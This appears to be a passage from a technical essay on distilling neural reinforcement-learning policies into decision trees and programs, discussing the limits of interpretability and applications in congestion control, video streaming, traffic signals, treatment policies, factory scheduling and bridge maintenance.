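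The behavioural and internal approaches can also guide each other. In the maze study, the statistical model showed that the agent had two destinations and that visible distance affected its choice, which gave the researchers a reason to look for a signal that tracks the cheese. Similarly, the Pong tree's test on the opponent's paddle led to an experiment on the pixel networks.

### Several mechanisms can pass the same tests

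A network's inner workings can also have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true, and then searched exhaustively for explanations.

The researchers found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that give every correct answer on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and tested them against the network using interchange interventions. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 placements within the network. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 with two units per layer and 910,000 with five.

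The networks were tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so the tests could rule out few wrong explanations. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four functions. The Sokoban account has passed more varied tests, including a successful prediction about a much larger board, but a rival account might pass them too.

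Having several interpretations of a network is sometimes harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so "bidirectional search" and a description of the individual weights can both be right. However, Méloux and colleagues fixed the kind of explanation and counted only incompatible ones. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) suggests that networks often contain several different mechanisms for the same function, so the network itself may also lack a single mechanism.

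Interventions on the network can rule out candidate explanations that its behaviour cannot, such as the 768-entry table, so studying the internals can reveal more than a surrogate does. However, interventions sometimes leave more than one candidate, which weakens the case for internal study.

### When a summary of behaviour is enough

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) concludes that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. If it agrees 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the user now has two models to troubleshoot. The first step of this argument has a gap, since the exact trees show that a perfect copy can be far too large to read. The rest of the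 argument does not depend on that step.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such a fitted model a "summary of predictions", a term that also suits many distilled trees.

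Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS. In a project on electrical failures in New York, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of one another on the same data. Both are prediction tasks with meaningful features. The advice applies well to CartPole or Pong with object positions, but less well to simulated robots such as the half-cheetah, where readable policies have often lost much of the return.

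For some purposes, a summary is enough. An operator who wants to know when a controller will switch a power line can use a tree that predicts this reliably, whatever happens inside the network. Méloux and colleagues describe this as a pragmatic position, in which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the system. Such a summary works while conditions resemble those in the sample, but it can fail when they change. In the ring of rooms, the tree predicted the planner perfectly until someone locked a door.

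### Claims that a surrogate supports

High action agreement on a suitable sample supports the following claims:

- In similar states, the network will usually take the action that the surrogate predicts.
- A policy as simple as the surrogate can reproduce most of the network's actions in those states.
- The features in the surrogate's tests help to predict the network's actions, so they are good candidates for experiments.

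It does not support these claims without further evidence:

- The network applies the surrogate's tests, or computes its intermediate variables. This needs interventions on the network's activations.
- The network relies on one feature and not on another that varies with it, or ignores a feature that the surrogate leaves out. This needs experiments that change the features separately.
- The network plans, stores a map or represents a goal. Probes can suggest this, and interventions can test it.
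- The network will act as the surrogate does in unfamiliar conditions. This needs tests in those conditions, or an exact conversion of the network.
- Editing a particular weight or activation will correct a fault. This needs the edit itself, followed by a new measurement of the network's behaviour.

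## Putting extracted policies to work in computer networks, medicine and industry

A decision tree that replaces a neural network has to run fast enough, fit on the device and earn a good return in real conditions. Few published policies have met all three requirements. None of the studies below reports a distilled policy in routine use, although companies may be using some without disclosing it.

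| Strongest evidence | Applications |
|---|---|
| Routine service | none |
| Real hardware | data-centre congestion control, data-centre flow scheduling |
| Real records | video streaming |
| Simulation, emulation or benchmark problems | internet congestion control, traffic signals, factory scheduling, bridge maintenance, the heat pump described earlier |

### Video streaming and flow scheduling

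*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces Metis, which converts neural controllers for computer networks into decision trees. One of these controllers, Pensieve, chooses among six bitrates for the next four seconds of an online video, using recent download speeds and the amount of video already buffered. Another, AuTO, sets the priority, speed and route of data flows between servers.

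Metis follows VIPER closely, but it hands control to the teacher when the tree deviates from the teacher's path, and it prunes the finished tree. Using VIPER's weights improved viewing quality on 73 per cent of the recorded connections, but the median gain was only 1.5 per cent.

| | Video streaming | Scheduling of long flows |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 200 | 2,000 |
| Action agreement | 84.3% | 93.6% |
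| Loss of performance | under 0.6% | under 2% |

The savings are much larger than the losses. Pensieve runs in the viewer's browser, which must first download the neural network. At the average connection speed in the tests, this adds 9.4 seconds to the page's loading time, while the tree adds 0.06 seconds. AuTO takes 62 milliseconds per decision, and many short flows finish before it makes one. The tree is 27 times as fast, so it could schedule more flows individually, which cut average completion times by 1.5 per cent on one workload and 4.4 per cent on the other. The tree also ran on a programmable network card, where a decision took 9.4 microseconds.

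The Pensieve tree's 200 leaves are tedious to read, but its first two levels are informative. They test the bitrate of the previous video segment, which existing hand-written rules do not emphasise. Meng and colleagues therefore connected that input directly to the network's output layer and retrained the network. Viewing quality rose by 5.1 per cent on the test data, which suggests that the feature matters for the task.

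The researchers also noticed that Pensieve rarely chose either of two middle bitrates. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best policy is to stay at 2,850, but Pensieve chose that bitrate only 0.4 per cent of the time and kept jumping between 1,850 and 4,300. The tree copied this fault, as an accurate explanation should. To get a better replacement, the researchers duplicated examples of the neglected bitrates until each bitrate made up about 1 per cent of the data. The new tree beat the network by about 1 per cent on average. Counting the network's choices would also have revealed the fault, and earlier work had already reported it. The tree's advantage was that it was quick to repair, since fitting a tree took less than 40 seconds and training Pensieve takes at least four hours.

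### Congestion control

Congestion control sets how fast each sender transmits. If the senders together exceed a link's capacity, queues build up and the network drops packets. In *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022) put a distilled policy on the network cards of a working cluster, the strongest hardware test among these cases. They wrote at the time that no learned congestion control was in production.

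The cards had to make each decision within about 2 microseconds, using at most hundreds of bytes of memory and no floating-point numbers. The original recurrent network, with 2,753 weights, did not fit. The researchers shrank it, then replaced its recurrent memory with a short window of past inputs, and finally distilled the result into at most ten boosted trees of depth four. The table shows results from real cards when 64 flows converged on one receiver. Goodput is the share of the link's capacity that carries useful data.

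| Policy | Decision time | Goodput | Packets lost per flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network | 450 µs | 0.33 | 60,000 |
| Small network without memory | 17 µs | 0.31 | 60,000 |
| Boosted trees | 0.9 µs | 0.86 | 1.6 |

The memoryless neural network and the trees performed almost identically in a simulator that gave them the same decision time, so the trees' advantage on the cards came from their speed. With only 16 flows, where slow decisions did less harm, the neural networks did slightly better than the trees (0.91 versus 0.86).

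The researchers then tested the trees on a cluster of 64 machines against DCQCN and Swift, two established hand-designed methods. With 4,096 flows to one receiver, the trees lost an average of 2.8 packets per flow, compared with 25.7 for DCQCN and 9.1 for Swift. DCQCN had slightly higher goodput in tests of this kind but much longer delays. The Swift comparison is less certain because the researchers had to write their own version of Swift.

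This surrogate worked as a replacement, but it is hard to read. A single tree small enough for the card performed poorly, and the surrogate's sum of ten trees has no single path to follow. To explain the policy, Fuhrer and colleagues fed it nine combinations of past and present conditions and recorded its outputs, as one would with a neural network. They found, for example, that it cuts the sending rate by 8 per cent when a link that was underused has just reached its target, apparently in anticipation of other senders speeding up.

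In *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*, Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) obtained a more readable policy for ordinary internet traffic. Their tree tests quantities such as whether delays are rising, and it stores one bit recording whether the connection is recovering from congestion. The tree took 23 microseconds to make a decision, compared with 864 for the neural network. On an emulated 30-megabit-per-second link that dropped packets at random, the tree averaged 28.4 megabits per second and the neural network 27.6. CUBIC, a widely used standard method, averaged 1.3 because it treated the random losses as congestion.

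The single tree did worse than the network when the link's capacity kept changing. Sharan and colleagues therefore divided network conditions into four groups, trained a teacher for each group and distilled each teacher into a tree. A simple classifier uses current measurements to choose among the trees. This version took 37 microseconds and followed the changing capacity more closely than the network did. The four trees have similar structures and differ mainly in their thresholds, so an engineer who understands one can understand the others fairly quickly.

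### Traffic signals

Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *SymLight*, cite a figure of less than 5 per cent for the share of signalised intersections in North America that use adaptive signals of any kind. They attribute the slow adoption of neural controllers to their opacity, cheap roadside hardware, and rewards that measure local queues when the authorities care about total travel time. Their method searches for a formula without a teacher and uses average travel time as the reward. The formula computes a priority for each movement through the intersection from vehicle counts on the lanes it leaves and enters, and the signal turns green for the combination of movements with the highest total. *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (2019) found that a readable control function could cut delays by up to 30 per cent compared with common sensor-triggered signals and compete with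 a neural controller.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, do use neural teachers. Theirs is one of the few clear cases of a language model distilling reinforcement learning networks. The model writes a formula f that scores each possible green phase from the traffic x that it would serve:

score of phase p at intersection i = f(x) + β

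All intersections share f. The bonus β is specific to one phase at one intersection, and a numerical search sets it to maximise agreement with the teacher's recorded choices. The method then ranks programs by

action agreement + exp(min(Δ, 0))

where Δ is the relative improvement in travel time over the teacher. A program that makes journeys 5 per cent longer scores 0.95 on the second term, so about five extra percentage points of agreement would make up for it. Beating the teacher earns nothing extra. The agreement figure comes from the same records that set the bonuses, so it probably overstates agreement on new traffic.

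In a simulator with seven road networks, the programs were competitive with most of their neural teachers and shortened the average journey compared with several of them. The case for replacing the neural controllers is stronger when the city changes. After a move from Manhattan to Los Angeles, three of them made journeys 2, 21 and 52 per cent longer on average, with wide variation, and the other two could not run because the intersections there have different phases. A program can be transferred by keeping f and setting every β to zero, and Xie and colleagues report that the programs transferred better than the neural controllers.

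### Treatment policies and hospital records

Reinforcement learning can also recommend treatments, such as fluids and drugs for sepsis, ventilator settings or insulin doses. A tree would suit this work because a doctor could check each recommendation against the patient's condition. But DAgger can't be used with real patients, so outside a simulator, both distilling the tree and estimating its return have to rely on past records.

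One way to make that estimate is to reweight the patients in the records. Each patient's outcome receives the weight

product over all decisions of (tree's probability of the recorded action / doctors' probability of it)

If a tree always gives the same answer in the same state, a patient's record gets zero weight as soon as the doctors choose a different action. Suppose a treatment involves ten decisions and the doctors choose the tree's action 70 per cent of the time. Only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent, of patients received the tree's whole treatment. Out of 1,000 records, the estimate rests on about 28, each counted roughly 35 times. Running the tree in a model of how patients respond avoids this loss of data, but the estimate then depends on the model's accuracy.

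Confounding is a more serious problem. It occurs when something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have the same low blood pressure. Half of them look gravely ill to their doctors, but nobody records this. A drug lowers the death rate from 40 to 30 per cent among the gravely ill and from 10 to 8 per cent among the others. Doctors give it to 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second.

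| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 135 of 450 | 20 of 50 |
| Others | 4 of 50 | 45 of 450 |
| All, as the records show them | 139 of 500 (28%) | 65 of 500 (13%) |

A network trained on these records would learn to withhold the drug, and a tree that copied it exactly would contain the rule "if blood pressure is low, do not give the drug". The reweighted estimate would also favour this rule, putting survival at 87 per cent, because it is calculated from the same records. In fact, giving the drug to everyone would reduce deaths from 25 to 19 per cent.

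A doctor who read this rule would probably object to it, which is an advantage over a neural network. However, the same bias can also make a useless drug look helpful, and the resulting rule may seem sensible. Better records of how ill patients are would reduce the bias, but a randomised trial is the most reliable test.

### Factory schedules and bridge repairs

Two studies from 2026 train readable policies for industry without a teacher. ProRL, the method in *Scheduling That Speaks*, decides the order in which machines work on a set of jobs. Factories often use simple dispatching rules for this, such as "shortest operation first". A ProRL program chooses among five such rules based on shop-floor conditions, such as the share of machines that are free. One published program uses two tests to choose among three rules.

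The table shows how much longer each method's schedule takes than the best known schedule. The neural network also chooses among the five rules, and the solver is a general-purpose optimiser that was given an hour per problem.

| Jobs and machines | Best single rule | Neural network | ProRL program | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| 50 and 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
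| 100 and 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

Training took an average of 22 minutes for the program and 70 minutes for the network. Both were trained separately on each problem, so these results do not show how a program would handle new jobs. A factory that knows all its jobs in advance would do better with the solver, except on the largest problems. A program might be more useful when machines break down or orders arrive late, but the benchmarks include no such events.

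*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* trains a soft tree to choose each year between doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement for steel girders. Its inputs are the shares of the girders in four conditions, from best (s₁) to worst (s₄). The soft tree had 9,216 parameters. After hardening and pruning, one test remained:

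```
if 5.72 × s1 − 0.663 × s2 − 3.88 <= 0:
    repair
else:
    maintain
```

These are the average long-run costs in simulation, including the risk of failure:

| Policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,541 |
| One-test tree | 1,591 |
| One-test tree with an added agency rule | 1,561 |
| Optimised reliability thresholds | 1,759 |
| Optimal action for the commonest condition | 2,133 |

Each average is uncertain by roughly 20 to 40, so the first three rows are too close to rank with confidence, but the tree is still clearly cheaper than the two conventional policies.

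The rule is short enough to check by hand, and a check shows that it can select less work for girders in worse condition. If 70 per cent of the girders are in the best condition and 30 per cent in the second best, the sum is −0.07 and the tree selects repair. If the 30 per cent are in the worst condition instead, the sum is 0.12 and the tree selects only maintenance. The added agency rule, which requires rehabilitation whenever more than 10 per cent of girders are in the worst condition, happens to cover this case. The study includes that rule as an example of how easily an agency can add its own requirements to a tree. It also warns against using the policy directly until bridge owners have checked the assumed costs and rates of decay.

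### Preparing a policy for service

The hardware limits should come first, because they may determine the form of the surrogate. On NVIDIA's network cards, they ruled out every neural network the researchers tried and a single small tree. Decision time should be measured on the actual device and included as a delay in the simulator. Otherwise, a policy that is too slow to use may perform best in simulation.

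Experts can then review the rules, preferably by working through extreme cases as well as reading the tests. For example, the bridge rule looks reasonable until someone tries it on a bridge with many girders in the worst condition. Every edit creates a new policy, so its return must be measured again and any proofs the operator relies on must be redone. It also helps to run the policy alongside the existing controller for a while, recording its decisions without carrying them out.

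Conditions will drift after launch, and operators can watch for this by tracking the return and comparing the inputs that reach each leaf with those in the training data. Refitting a tree takes seconds or minutes, but it helps only if the neural teacher still acts well. If a traffic controller trained in Manhattan performs poorly in Los Angeles, distilling it into a new tree would not fix that. Sometimes a smaller adjustment is enough, such as retuning the bonuses at each intersection without changing the shared formula.

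A decision tree gives an answer in every state, even an unfamiliar one, without indicating when that answer is a guess. Similarly, the classifier that chooses among the four congestion-control trees always picks the nearest group, even if none is close. A simple safeguard is to store the range of each input seen in training and switch to a fallback when a reading falls outside it, such as a fixed signal timetable, a standard congestion-control method or a human operator. This misses unfamiliar combinations of ordinary readings. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples can detect these, but takes more memory. Runtime monitors can also check for danger. The fallback needs testing from the states in which it would take over, since a controller that works well from a normal start may not recover from a bad one.
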